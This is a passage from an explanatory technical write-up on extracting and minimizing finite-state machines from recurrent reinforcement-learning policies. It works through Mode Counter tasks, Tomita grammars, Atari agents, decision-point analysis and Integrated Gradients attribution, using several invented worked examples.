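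"Regardless of the current state" therefore covers only the combinations that occurred. A column with a single entry always passes this test because it has no other entries to compare.

### One recorded run, three different machines

An invented example shows how much the free choices can matter. An agent goes through four states in a fixed cycle and receives a different observation before entering each one. Observation $o_1$ takes it to $s_1$, $o_2$ to $s_2$, $o_3$ to $s_3$ and $o_4$ to $s_4$, after which $o_1$ comes again. The actions in the four states are up, up, down and down (U, U, D, D). The agent starts in $s_4$. However long the run, it fills only four of the 16 cells:

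| State (action) | $o_1$ | $o_2$ | $o_3$ | $o_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ (U) | – | $s_2$ | – | – |
| $s_2$ (U) | – | – | $s_3$ | – |
| $s_3$ (D) | – | – | – | $s_4$ |
| $s_4$ (D) | $s_1$ | – | – | – |

Each of the 12 empty cells could hold any of the four states, so about 16.8 million ($4^{12}$) complete tables are consistent with this run.

**Merging the states first.** States $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same action, and no column has an entry in both rows, so they are compatible. The same is true of $s_3$ and $s_4$. Every other pair has conflicting actions. The maximal compatibles are therefore P = {$s_1$, $s_2$} and Q = {$s_3$, $s_4$}. They cover all four states, and they are closed because each symbol has only one recorded next state. The new table is:

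| State (action) | $o_1$ | $o_2$ | $o_3$ | $o_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (U) | – | P | Q | – |
| Q (D) | P | – | – | Q |

The machine needs at least two states to produce both actions. Every symbol now leads to a single state, so the machine looks reactive. If the empty cells in the transition table can be filled with any state, $o_1$ and $o_2$ can merge into one symbol that always leads to P, and $o_3$ and $o_4$ into one that always leads to Q. The finished machine has two states and two symbols.

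The same two-state table also allows a different merger. Columns $o_1$ and $o_3$ have no row in common, so they can merge into a symbol that takes P to Q and Q to P. Columns $o_2$ and $o_4$ can then merge into a symbol that leaves the state unchanged. This machine also has two states and two symbols, but it is not reactive, because the agent needs its memory to know which action it is switching from.

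**Merging the observations first.** In the original table, no two columns have an entry in the same row. All four observations can therefore merge into one symbol, written $*$ here:

| State (action) | $*$ |
|---|---|
| $s_1$ (U) | $s_2$ |
| $s_2$ (U) | $s_3$ |
| $s_3$ (D) | $s_4$ |
| $s_4$ (D) | $s_1$ |

This table has no gaps, and none of its states can merge. States $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same action, but their next states, $s_2$ and $s_3$, have different actions. States $s_3$ and $s_4$ can't merge for the same reason. The machine is a four-state counter that ignores its observations, so it looks open-loop.

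Starting from $s_4$, or from Q, which contains it, all three machines repeat up, up, down, down on the recorded observations. They differ when the observations arrive in another order. The next table gives the action each machine takes if the agent has just received $o_1$ and entered $s_1$ or P:

| Next observation | Reactive machine | Switching machine | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $o_1$ | U | D | U |
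| $o_2$ (recorded) | U | U | U |
| $o_3$ | D | D | U |
| $o_4$ | D | U | U |

The machines match only in the recorded case. Choosing between them would require either a run with the observations in a different order or a direct test of the network on the missing combinations.

The first merger doesn't depend on having four states. Whenever each observation symbol occurs in only one row of the table, all states with the same action can merge, leaving a machine with one state per action in which every symbol leads to a single state. Any policy run on observations that never repeat would reduce to such a machine, even a policy that counts steps and ignores its observations. This matters for Pong, where 372 symbols occurred across 373 states. The minimal machine looks reactive, but a later analysis found an open-loop policy. The same reasoning doesn't explain the small machines for Breakout and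 Space Invaders, which have more states than actions. Unless the program missed a smaller machine, some symbol must have led to different actions from states that share an action.

### What minimization preserves

Koul and colleagues describe the minimal machine as equivalent to the original. If the transition table has gaps, this means that the two machines behave the same on the recorded transitions. According to *MeMin*'s documentation, the small machine must behave like the original on all input sequences for which the original is defined, and it may also be defined on others.

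We can prove the guarantee by following both machines along a recorded run. Suppose that at some step the original is in state $s$ and the small machine is in a set that contains $s$. All states in the set have the same action, so both machines take that action. When the next symbol arrives, the original moves to a recorded next state, and because the cover is closed, the small machine moves to a set that contains that state. The two machines therefore keep taking the same actions as long as the run uses only recorded transitions.

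In a deterministic game that always starts the same way, the run never leaves the recorded path. Danesh and colleagues minimized two machines for each of seven Atari games, and all 14 scored exactly the same as before minimization. The proof predicts this result, so the unchanged scores are not evidence that the minimal machines match the policies outside the recorded path.

Merged states also don't need to have anything in common beyond their actions and recorded transitions. In the invented example, $s_1$ and $s_2$ could be the start and the end of a rally. Danesh and colleagues object that minimization merges situations a person would consider unrelated, and show four quite different Pong screens that all lead to the same state of a minimal machine.

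### Scores that fell after minimization

Outside deterministic games, the recorded runs can't cover everything the agent will meet. Danesh and colleagues also tested three control tasks that involve chance. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in Acrobot it swings a two-part arm up to a given height, and in Lunar Lander it lands a craft by firing thrusters. The documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms has results from separate experiments on the same tasks.

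| Task | Source | States before | States after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Danesh and colleagues | 1,426 | 41 | 180.4 | 165 |
| Lunar Lander | Danesh and colleagues | 1,389 | 19 | 204.9 | 147 |
| Lunar Lander | Ecosyste.ms | 1,502 | 52 | 198 | 115 |
| Acrobot | Danesh and colleagues | 12 | 3 | −77.1 | −80 |
| Acrobot | Danesh and colleagues | 42 | 3 | −77.1 | −86 |
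| Acrobot | Ecosyste.ms | 769 | 11 | −73.95 | −89.4 |
| CartPole | Danesh and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 500 | 500 |
| CartPole | Danesh and colleagues | 8 | 3 | 500 | 500 |
| CartPole | Ecosyste.ms | 27 | 4 | 500 | 500 |

All six Lunar Lander and Acrobot machines scored lower after minimization. In Lunar Lander, the losses ranged from 9% to 42%. In Acrobot, where each step before the arm reaches its target costs one point, the minimal machines took about 3, 9 and 15 more steps. Neither source reports error bars, and the smallest differences could be due to chance, but all six are losses and the largest are substantial.

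The likely explanation, which neither source tested, is that the minimal machines encountered combinations of state and symbol that were missing from the recorded runs. The next state then comes from whatever entry made the merger possible, regardless of what the policy would have done. The Acrobot results fit this explanation. The three tables have 456, 8,400 and about 499,000 cells, and the loss grows with table size, as expected if larger tables have a greater share of gaps. But three machines are too few to establish a trend, and the Lunar Lander tables are too similar in size to add evidence. The CartPole machines kept their full score even though the starting positions are random. The policies may rarely encounter a new combination, or the task may tolerate a few wrong moves.

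Part of the loss could instead come from gaps in the table. If the scores before minimization come from running the network, they measure a system that can compute a next code for any combination, while the minimal machine has only its table. A new episode can also produce a feature code that has no column, and the program then needs a fallback rule. Separating these causes would require counting how often a test run reaches an empty cell or a feature code with no column, and comparing the minimal machine's next state with the network's each time.

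The empty-cell explanation doesn't fit one Atari result on Ecosyste.ms. In Chopper Command, minimization reduced a machine from 3,710 states to 38, and its score fell from 4,000 to 1,890, far more than the slight variation described in the documentation. If the game was deterministic, as in Koul and colleagues' other Atari experiments, a correctly minimized machine would have repeated the recorded run and scored 4,000 again. Either the test run differed from the recorded one, or the program merged incompatible states.

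## What minimal machines showed in synthetic tasks and six Atari games

Koul and colleagues first extracted machines for tasks where they already knew the correct machine, and the method usually recovered it. They then applied the method to six Atari agents, without knowing in advance what the machines would look like or how large they would be. It produced mostly small machines, which they sorted by whether the policy used its memory, its observations or both.

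### The Mode Counter environments

In a Mode Counter environment, a hidden mode determines which action is correct, and the agent has to work out which mode is active. There are $M$ modes and $M$ actions, one for each mode, and Koul and colleagues always use four. Three other settings define the environment:

- The lifespan $\Delta(m)$ is the number of steps for which mode $m$ stays active.
- The transition distribution $P$ gives the probability of each possible next mode, and of each possible first mode.
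- The count set $C$ determines when observations are informative.

The hidden state is a pair $(m_t, c_t)$, where $m_t$ is the active mode and $c_t$ is the number of steps since it began, counting from 0. When $c_t$ reaches $\Delta(m_t) - 1$, the mode's lifespan is over and the next step begins a new mode.

The agent observes only a number between 0 and 1. If the count is in $C$, this number comes from the quarter of the range that belongs to the active mode, which is 0 to 0.25 for mode 1, 0.25 to 0.5 for mode 2, and so on. At any other count it comes from the whole range at random and gives no information about the mode. (The formula in the appendix is off by one and would place mode 4 above 1, but the machines drawn there use these quarters.)

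Koul and colleagues built three environments from these settings.

In **Amnesia**, every lifespan is one step and $C = \{0\}$, so every observation is informative. The modes follow each other at random. The agent can always choose correctly from the current observation, so remembering earlier ones doesn't help.

In the **Blind** task, the count set is empty, so no observation is informative. The modes follow a fixed sequence, and some last longer than one step. The agent has to learn the sequence and keep track of its position in it.

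In **Tracker**, modes follow each other at random, as in Amnesia, but can last longer than one step. Since $C = \{0\}$, only the first observation of each mode is informative. The agent has to read that observation, remember the mode, and count the steps until the next informative one.

A short run of Tracker shows why it requires both memory and observations. In this invented example, modes 1 to 4 last one, two, three and four steps:

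| Step | Mode | Count | Observation | Informative? | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | yes | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.10 | no | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.90 | no | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | yes | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 | yes | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.30 | no | 4 |

The agent observes 0.10 at both step 2 and step 4, but the correct actions differ. At step 2 it should ignore the number, because mode 3 has not ended yet.

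A Moore machine for Tracker needs one state for each combination of mode and count, which makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 states with these lifespans. The next state depends on the observation only in the four states at the end of a lifespan, because in the other six the mode continues.

### Machines for Amnesia, Blind and Tracker

Each agent for these tasks had a GRU with eight units. Koul and colleagues knew the optimal policy, so they trained the agents to imitate it instead of using reinforcement learning. All three agents imitated it perfectly on the training data. The researchers then extracted four machines from each agent, with four or eight code units for the memory and four or eight for the features.

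| Environment | States before minimization | Symbols before | States after | Symbols after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 6–7 | 5–7 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Blind | 12, 12, 13 and "5" | 6–8 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| Tracker, three machines | 23–91 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 100% |
| Tracker, fourth machine | 58 | 5 | 50 | 4 | 98% |

Eleven of the 12 minimal machines match the correct ones exactly. In Amnesia's machine, the next state depends only on the current symbol, so the policy is reactive. Blind's machine has one symbol and steps through its ten states regardless of what the agent observes. The three correct Tracker machines each have ten states and four symbols, so the lifespans in that environment must also add up to ten.

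The Blind results include a machine with five states before minimization and ten after. The five is probably an error, since merging states can't increase their number and the sequence requires ten. The copy of the results on Ecosyste.ms lists 15 states before minimization, which suggests that the published table is missing a digit.

Blind also shows that the feature bottleneck may produce distinctions the policy never uses. The agent's observations carry no information, yet the bottleneck gave them six to eight different codes. The QBN learns to reconstruct the features whether or not they affect the action. Only merging the symbols later showed that the differences didn't matter.

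The fourth Tracker machine, with four code units per QBN, came from the one network that fine-tuning did not restore to a perfect score. It has 50 states, five times as many as the task requires. Minimization preserves all of the network's recorded behavior, including its mistakes, so a few rare mistakes can prevent many states from merging. Suppose two memory codes both stand for "mode 3, one step left", but the same symbol takes one to the correct next state and the other to a wrong one. Those two codes can't merge, nor can two earlier codes that lead to them on the same symbol, and so on back through the table.

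Weiss and colleagues describe the same weakness in older extraction methods. If a method divides the network's memory space in the wrong places, the automaton can contain unnecessary states even after minimization.

### The seven Tomita grammars

The second test used the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules that each accept some strings of 0s and 1s and reject the rest. Researchers have used them since the 1980s to test methods for learning automata. Koul and colleagues turned each grammar into a task with two actions, "accept" and "reject". The agent reads a string one symbol at a time and receives a reward if its action on the last symbol is correct.

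Each agent had a GRU with ten units, trained by imitation on strings of 1 to 50 symbols, half of them acceptable. The input already consists of discrete symbols, so these agents needed a bottleneck only for the memory. Koul and colleagues tried 8 and 16 code units. The table gives the number of states after minimization, with the accuracy in brackets where it is below 100%:

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | Smallest correct machine | 8 units | 16 units |
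|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | "10" repeated | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | no "000" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | 115 (96%) | 4 |
| 6 | numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 12 (98%) | 11 (99%) |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any part may be empty) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With 16 units, the method found the known minimal machine for every grammar except grammar 6. This is much stronger evidence than the accuracy figures, because a machine identical to the known one is correct for strings of every length. The accuracy figures come from only 100 test strings per grammar. For grammar 1, many of those strings probably also appeared in training, since the grammar accepts just 50 strings of up to 50 symbols.

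With eight units, the method also failed on grammar 5, although Koul and colleagues name grammar 6 as the only exception in the text of their paper. On their conference poster, they also write that the Tomita machines required no fine-tuning and were exact solutions. Their results contradict both claims. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the eight-unit network for grammar 5 from 95% to 96%, and its minimal machine has 115 states instead of four.

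The two failures have different causes. For grammar 5, the GRU had a perfect test score and the 16-unit bottleneck led to the correct machine, so the problem was the smaller bottleneck. For grammar 6, the GRU itself was only 99% accurate. A machine that reproduced this network faithfully would make the same mistakes, so it couldn't be the correct three-state machine.

The number of codes doesn't explain the failure on grammar 5. The eight-unit network used 192 memory codes, which minimization reduced to 115 states, while the 16-unit network used 316, which it reduced to four. A network can safely use many codes for the same situation, because minimization will merge them, but problems arise when one code covers two situations that the task requires the agent to tell apart.

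Mistakes also last longer in grammars 5 and 6 than in the others. In grammar 4, for example, the agent only has to count the latest 0s, and any 1 resets the count, so an error soon disappears. Once the string contains "000", the correct answer is always "reject". Grammar 5 requires the agent to track whether it has read an even or odd number of each symbol. Every symbol changes this record and nothing resets it, so a mistake persists until another mistake cancels it. In strings of up to 50 symbols, one wrong transition in several hundred steps would be enough to produce an error rate of 4%.

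Other methods have also had trouble with grammars 5 and 6. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes a GRU that has to choose among a limited number of memory states at each step. This GRU reached about 97% accuracy on the two grammars, and the automata extracted from it were wrong. An ordinary GRU with 100 units didn't reach 100% either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes grammars 5 and 6 from the rest because they accept and reject relatively balanced numbers of strings. Grammar 1, by contrast, rejects almost every random string.

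Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, tested extraction from imperfect networks by stopping some networks' training early, at no more than 90% accuracy. For grammars 5 and 6, the automata extracted by the query algorithm L\* had more than 100 states, while those extracted by clustering the memory vectors had close to the correct number.

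The clustering methods have an advantage here because the researcher sets the number of clusters in advance, which limits how many states the automaton can have. Dave and colleagues tried five increasing numbers of clusters for each network and kept the automaton that did best on validation data. By contrast, the QBN's eight three-valued units allow 6,561 codes. But a smaller automaton isn't necessarily a better description of the network. Limiting the number of states can leave out the network's mistakes, so the automaton matches the grammar more closely than it matches the network's actual behavior.

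### Six Atari agents and their machines

The six Atari agents played deterministic versions of their games through OpenAI Gym, a library of test environments. The games used a frame-skip of four, meaning that each action the agent chose was repeated for four frames before it saw the next screen. Koul and colleagues trained the agents with A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which several copies of an agent play in parallel and update a shared network. Each agent had a 32-unit GRU followed by a last layer with one output per action and another that predicted future reward. A3C uses this prediction in training, but it isn't needed in the extracted machine.

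Koul and colleagues cut the available actions to three in Pong and four in Space Invaders to make training and interpretation easier. Having fewer actions also allows smaller machines.

The paper describes its agents as state of the art, but the published scores it lists for comparison support this for only four of the six games. Its Space Invaders agent scored 1,820, while an earlier A3C agent with an LSTM scored 23,846. Its Freeway agent scored 21, while the Deep Q-Network scored 30.3. The comparison is rough because the earlier agents may have played under different conditions. Still, at least the Space Invaders machine probably describes a fairly weak player.

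Koul and colleagues extracted four machines per game, with 64 or 128 code units for the memory and 100 or 400 for the features. The ranges below cover all four:

| Game | Actions available | States before | Symbols before | States after | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3 | 373–383 | 371–374 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 6 | 26 or 49 | 1 | 24 or 33 | 1 |
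| Breakout | 4 | 1,583–1,898 | 1,514–1,874 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 4 | 1,495–1,931 | 1,457–1,921 | 6–12 | 27–35 |
| Boxing | 18 | 1,173–2,621 | 1,167–2,605 | 13–14 | 79–119 |

A machine's size before minimization does not reliably predict its size afterwards. Minimization shrinks two of the Boxing machines from 1,173 and 2,621 states to 13 and 14. Bowling has far fewer states than Pong before minimization but far more afterwards. The Bowling policy needs those states to track its position in a sequence of actions.

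Minimization didn't change any of the 24 scores, as expected in a deterministic game. Some agents had already lost points when Koul and colleagues inserted the bottlenecks, so the Breakout and Space Invaders machines represent weaker policies than the originals.

### Freeway and Bowling ignore the screen

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a busy road. The agent always goes up, whatever the cars are doing, and its machine has one state and one symbol even before minimization. Koul and colleagues note that a list of the agent's actions would have been enough to show this behavior, but they find it encouraging that their method revealed it too. They group Freeway with the open-loop policies, which ignore observations, though this policy doesn't need memory either.

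The Bowling agent performs an opening sequence of actions, then repeats a loop until the game ends. Koul and colleagues compare this behavior to Blind and note that the pattern isn't obvious from watching the agent play.

Because this machine has a single symbol, each state has only one possible next state. Once the machine returns to a state, it repeats everything that followed. Since the number of states is finite, this must happen if the run is long enough. The informative result is that so few states, 24 or 33, are enough for a full game with a score of 60, compared with 42.4 for the Deep Q-Network.

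The Bowling result doesn't depend on how the minimization program filled empty cells. All of the agent's screens had the same feature code before any merging, so the GRU received the same input at every step and the discretized agent could not have responded to the screen. The same is true of Freeway.

The original Bowling policy's score also remained 60, without any fine-tuning, when one constant vector replaced its features. This is some evidence that the policy didn't need them to reach that score, but it doesn't show whether the original features were also constant. The convolutional network may have produced the same output for every screen, or the QBN may have erased differences that the original policy responded to without gaining any points. Bowling machines don't always have a single symbol, since Danesh and colleagues later extracted some with more than 500.

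In Bowling, the versions with 64 and 128 memory code units both scored 60, but their minimal machines differ in size: one has 24 states and the other 33. With only one symbol, the sequence of actions fully determines the smallest machine, so two agents that took the same actions throughout a long game would have minimal machines of the same size. Unless the program missed a smaller machine, the two versions therefore took different actions at some point, and at least one departed from the original policy's actions.

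### Whether the Pong agent uses its memory

In the three-state Pong machine, each symbol leads to the same next state whatever state the machine is in. Koul and colleagues therefore interpret the machine as a set of rules that map individual screens to actions, and compare it to Amnesia.

Unlike the Bowling result, this interpretation depends on how the program handled empty cells, which made up almost all of the Pong table. If a symbol occurred after only one memory code, the program could treat the agent's response as the same for any other memory code.

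The Amnesia result doesn't settle the question, even though the method correctly identified that policy as reactive. Amnesia's table has few gaps because its observations are random. An open-loop policy also couldn't succeed there, because it can't predict a random sequence of modes. Similarly, no reactive policy can succeed in Blind. In deterministic Pong, both kinds of policy can win. An agent could replay the actions from a winning game without looking at the screen, or it could map each screen from that game to an action, as long as no screen ever requires two different actions. The score can't be used to tell which of these the agent does, and Koul and colleagues had no synthetic task with this ambiguity for checking the method.

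One of the four Pong machines also fits the reactive interpretation poorly. The minimal machine with 64 memory code units and 100 feature code units has four states, although the agent has only three actions. If each symbol had always led to the same action, all states with the same action could have merged, leaving at most three. So either the program kept a state that it could have merged, or at least one symbol led to different actions at different times, which would mean that this version of the agent used its memory. All four machines come from the same recurrent policy and have the same perfect score.

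A direct test of whether the Pong policy is reactive would replace the agent's hidden state with a constant vector before each update. If the policy is reactive, the agent should choose the same actions. Bowling's single feature code amounts to this kind of test for observations, but Koul and colleagues report no such test of Pong's memory.

### Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing

Koul and colleagues conclude from the transitions of the remaining machines that all three agents, like the Tracker agent, use both memory and observations. They give this conclusion in one sentence and don't describe individual states.

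The evidence for memory is fairly good in Breakout and Space Invaders, where the minimal machines have more states than the agents have actions. Unless the program missed smaller machines, some symbols must have led to different actions at different times, as with the four-state Pong machine, so the discretized agents must have used something besides the current symbol to choose their actions. The number of states provides no such evidence for Boxing, because the machines have only 13 or 14 states and the game has 18 actions, so every state could have a different action.

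The evidence that these agents use their observations is weaker, because minimization can make a policy look as if it responds to the screen when it doesn't. Suppose states A and C have the same action, and in the recorded run symbol $o_1$ took the agent from A to B and symbol $o_2$ took it from C to D. Each state has only one recorded next state, so nothing suggests that the screen affected where the agent went. If minimization merges A and C, the new state leads to B on $o_1$ and to D on $o_2$, so the agent now appears to choose between them based on what it sees.

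An open-loop policy could therefore produce a minimal machine with many symbols and many apparent choices. Before states are merged, a state has two different next states only if the network moved from the same memory code to two different ones. Evidence that the agents respond to the screen has to come from the larger, unmerged machines, which have thousands of states.

### No meanings for the states or symbols

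Koul and colleagues did not fully analyze what the states and symbols mean in any of the Atari machines. In the Mode Counter environments, the meanings were known in advance. A state of the Tracker machine stands for a mode and a count, and a symbol stands for a quarter of the range of observations. A state in the Breakout machine has an action and a row of transitions, but these don't show whether it represents the direction of the ball, a stage of the game or something people have no concept for.

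Koul and colleagues note that many of the machines are small enough to write out and analyze by hand, but they expect analysis to be difficult for moderately complex policies, because a person would first have to understand the observations. One of the Breakout machines reduces 1,874 feature codes to 30 symbols, so each symbol stands for about 62 codes on average, and the screens that produce those codes may have nothing visible in common. They leave this problem to future visualization and interaction tools, and suggest that existing tools for analyzing finite-state machines could also check formal properties of the policies.

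## Finding decision points in the machine before it is minimized

Danesh and colleagues, who include two of the original method's three authors, argue that minimization makes the extracted machines hard to interpret because it merges states regardless of what is happening in the game. They therefore analyze the machine before minimization, when it has hundreds or thousands of states, and look for decision points, which are states where different observations lead to different next states. For each decision point, they examine how the observations differ between branches and test whether the score depends on having those branches.

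### What minimization does to decision points

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. One minimal machine for the game has a state with branches for four very different screens. The first is from early in the game, when most of the dots are left. Two are from the middle, one with no ghost threatening the player and one with a ghost very close. The fourth is from near the end, when few dots remain.

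A handful of chosen screens is weak evidence, since even a meaningful state could include screens that look different. The number of decision points is stronger evidence. In all but one of the minimal machines in Danesh and colleagues' main comparison, every state is a decision point, and minimization often increased their number. The clearest case is a Boxing agent trained with another algorithm, R2D2. Its original machine had 1,320 states and no decision points, so it never branched on an observation. The minimal version has 15 states, all of them decision points, so it appears to branch on observations in every state.

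In a small invented example of this, an agent plays a ball game in rounds. Its machine is in state 0 during the title screen, states 1 to 6 during a round, and state 7 once the game is over.

| State (action) | Recorded transitions |
|---|---|
| 0 (wait) | $a$ → 0, $b$ → 1 |
| 1 (up) | $c$ → 2, $d$ → 2 |
| 2 (up) | $e$ → 2, $f$ → 3 |
| 3 (wait) | $g$ → 4, $h$ → 5 |
| 4 (up) | $i$ → 6 |
| 5 (down) | $j$ → 6 |
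| 6 (wait) | $k$ → 1, $l$ → 7 |
| 7 (wait) | $m$ → 7 |

States 0, 2, 3 and 6 are decision points. State 1 isn't, because both of its observations lead to state 2. The agent makes a real choice about how to play only in state 3, where it goes up after $g$ and down after $h$.

Each symbol occurs in only one row, so minimization can merge all states that have the same action. The four "wait" states become W, the three "up" states become U, and state 5 becomes D. From W, the symbols $b$, $g$ and $k$ lead to U, $h$ leads to D, and $a$, $l$ and $m$ lead back to W. The minimized machine doesn't show that $g$ and $h$ were alternatives at the same moment of a round, that $b$ ended the title screen, or that $l$ ended the game.

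### Four ways to simplify the drawing

A machine with a thousand states is too large to read as a graph, so Danesh and colleagues simplify the way it is drawn. Their four reductions apply to the invented machine as follows:

- **Parallel arcs.** The arrows for $c$ and $d$ both go from state 1 to state 2, so the drawing needs only one arrow, labelled "$c$ or $d$".
- **Loop unrolling.** Suppose that in every round the agent receives $e$ twice in state 2 and then $f$. The loop always takes the same number of turns, so the drawing can show three copies of state 2 in a row instead. None of the copies branches.
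- **Sequence.** State 1 and the three copies of state 2 now form a chain without branches. A single box labelled "up, four times" can replace them.
- **Start-up and termination.** The agent's actions have no effect during the title screen or after the game ends. Specially marked arrows stand for these two phases, and the branches at states 0 and 6 no longer count as decisions.

The remaining drawing shows a loop. The agent goes up four times and waits in state 3, which is the only decision point left. It then goes up or down, waits in state 6 and starts again.

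These reductions don't change what the agent does. Following a recorded run through the drawing gives the same actions in the same order, because each box stands for a fixed list of actions and each copied state keeps its action. The reductions shrink only the drawing, although Saulières describes them as ways of making the machine smaller. The machine itself keeps all its states and transitions.

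The reduction can be large. In one Bowling machine with 630 states, only five were true decision points, and in a Ms. Pac-Man machine the start-up and termination phases accounted for 15 of 34.

The drawing leaves out some of the machine's possible responses to its observations. If $f$ arrived after only one $e$, the machine would leave state 2 early, but the unrolled version doesn't show this. The same problem affects the count of decision points in any unminimized machine. A memory code that occurs only once in the recorded runs has only one recorded next state, so it can't be a decision point. If the bottleneck divides the memory so finely that codes rarely recur, the machine will look like a long path with few branches even when the policy uses every screen.

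### Differential attention

Once the drawing shows a decision point, the observations on its branches still have to be compared. Two Atari screens can differ in a few pixels that a person would overlook. Danesh and colleagues built a tool called differential attention that shows which pixels account for the difference in the codes:

1. Choose two branches and take one observation from each, $o_1$ and $o_2$.
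2. Run both observations through the network up to the observation bottleneck and compare their discrete codes. At least one unit must differ, since the two observations have different symbols.
3. For a unit that differs, take its continuous value $f$ just before rounding.
4. Calculate how much each pixel contributes to the difference between $f(o_1)$ and $f(o_2)$.

The last step uses Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It divides a network's output among the features of its input by comparing the input with a baseline. In image recognition the baseline is often a black image, which stands for the absence of any object. Danesh and colleagues use $o_2$ as the baseline for $o_1$:

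$$IG_i[f](o_1, o_2) = (o_{1,i} - o_{2,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(o_2 + \alpha(o_1 - o_2)\big)}{\partial o_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $o_{1,i}$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the first screen. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes in a straight line from $o_2$ to $o_1$. The integral is the average sensitivity of $f$ to pixel $i$ along the way, and the factor in front is the total change in that pixel. If $f$ is differentiable almost everywhere, the contributions add up to the difference they are meant to explain, a property called completeness:

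$$\sum_i IG_i[f](o_1, o_2) = f(o_1) - f(o_2)$$

In a small example, each screen has two pixels and a unit computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. The first screen is $o_1 = (0.9, 0.8)$, so $f(o_1) = 0.72$, which rounds to 1. The second is $o_2 = (0.1, 0.4)$, so $f(o_2) = 0.04$, which rounds to 0. The sensitivity of $f$ to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and its sensitivity to $x_2$ is $x_1$.

| Pixel | Change from $o_2$ to $o_1$ | Average sensitivity | Contribution |
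|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Sum | | | 0.68 |

The sum equals the actual difference, 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68. Using only the sensitivities at $o_1$ would give 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 1.00 and overstate the difference.

Averaging along a path is useful for bottleneck units because their activation function is nearly flat around −1, 0 and 1, so a unit close to one of these values has almost no sensitivity to any pixel. A path between two screens with different codes has to cross the steeper region between these values. A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the exact value, and they recommend checking that the contributions add up to the change in the unit's output.

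Using $o_2$ as the baseline also keeps the map focused on the decision. Any pixel that is the same in both screens contributes exactly zero, because the factor in front of the integral is zero. If the baseline were black, some of the contribution could go to walls and other objects that appear in both screens.

A pixel can still matter when its contribution is zero. If the second screen in the example were (0.1, 0.8), the second pixel would be the same in both screens, so its contribution would be zero and the first pixel would receive the whole difference of 0.64. But if the second pixel were black in both screens, $f$ would be 0 for both and the codes would not differ.

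Completeness doesn't determine a unique answer either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the entire change to the first number. Another method, which changes one number at a time and averages over both orders, assigns half to each. Both answers add up to the total change of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that none is free of assumptions and that users should report the baseline and path they chose.

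### Why an attention map is not an explanation

The usual attention maps, also called saliency maps, show which parts of a screen most influence an agent's output. Researchers often make them by blurring or masking small regions and measuring how much the output changes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed the use of these maps in reinforcement learning papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Only three had any experimental support more direct than the maps.

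They object partly to how the maps are made, which is by blurring or masking the screen. The game could never produce many of the resulting screens, and training doesn't ensure that the network responds to them sensibly. A large change in the output may therefore show only that the screen was strange.

They also tested popular interpretations with a version of the Atari games that lets the experimenter change the game's state. In Breakout, players can dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. A map with a bright spot on the tunnel seems to show that the agent aims there. If so, the bright spot should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it became fainter when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, so the tunnel alone could not explain it.

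In Amidar, another maze game, the displayed score was often as prominent on the saliency map as the player's figure. Altering the displayed score in four ways reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's prominence on the map followed much the same course as before, so the maps couldn't be used to tell changes that badly harmed the agent from changes that barely affected it. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them. Their agents had no recurrent memory, and they warn that repeated interventions would work less well on recurrent agents, which can memorize.

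Later work has not solved this problem. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that nobody can verify a saliency map of a deep network without independent knowledge of how the network works. They built a differentiable copy of the Atari console so that researchers can test explanation methods on a complex system whose workings they know completely. Such tests can expose faults in a method, but they don't show how an agent that plays on the console works.

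Differential attention avoids some of these faults. It compares $o_1$ and $o_2$, two screens that the agent actually saw, so it doesn't need a blurred or masked image. It also applies to a specific pair of branches, whereas an ordinary map highlights whatever influences the output, even when no alternative was available.

But the path from one screen to the other still goes through artificial images. If the ball is in a different place on each screen, the image halfway between them shows two half-bright balls, which the game never displays. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) raises this objection to straight paths in general and instead uses a curved path learned from real images. The problem should matter less when the two screens are nearly identical, because every blend is then close to a real screen.

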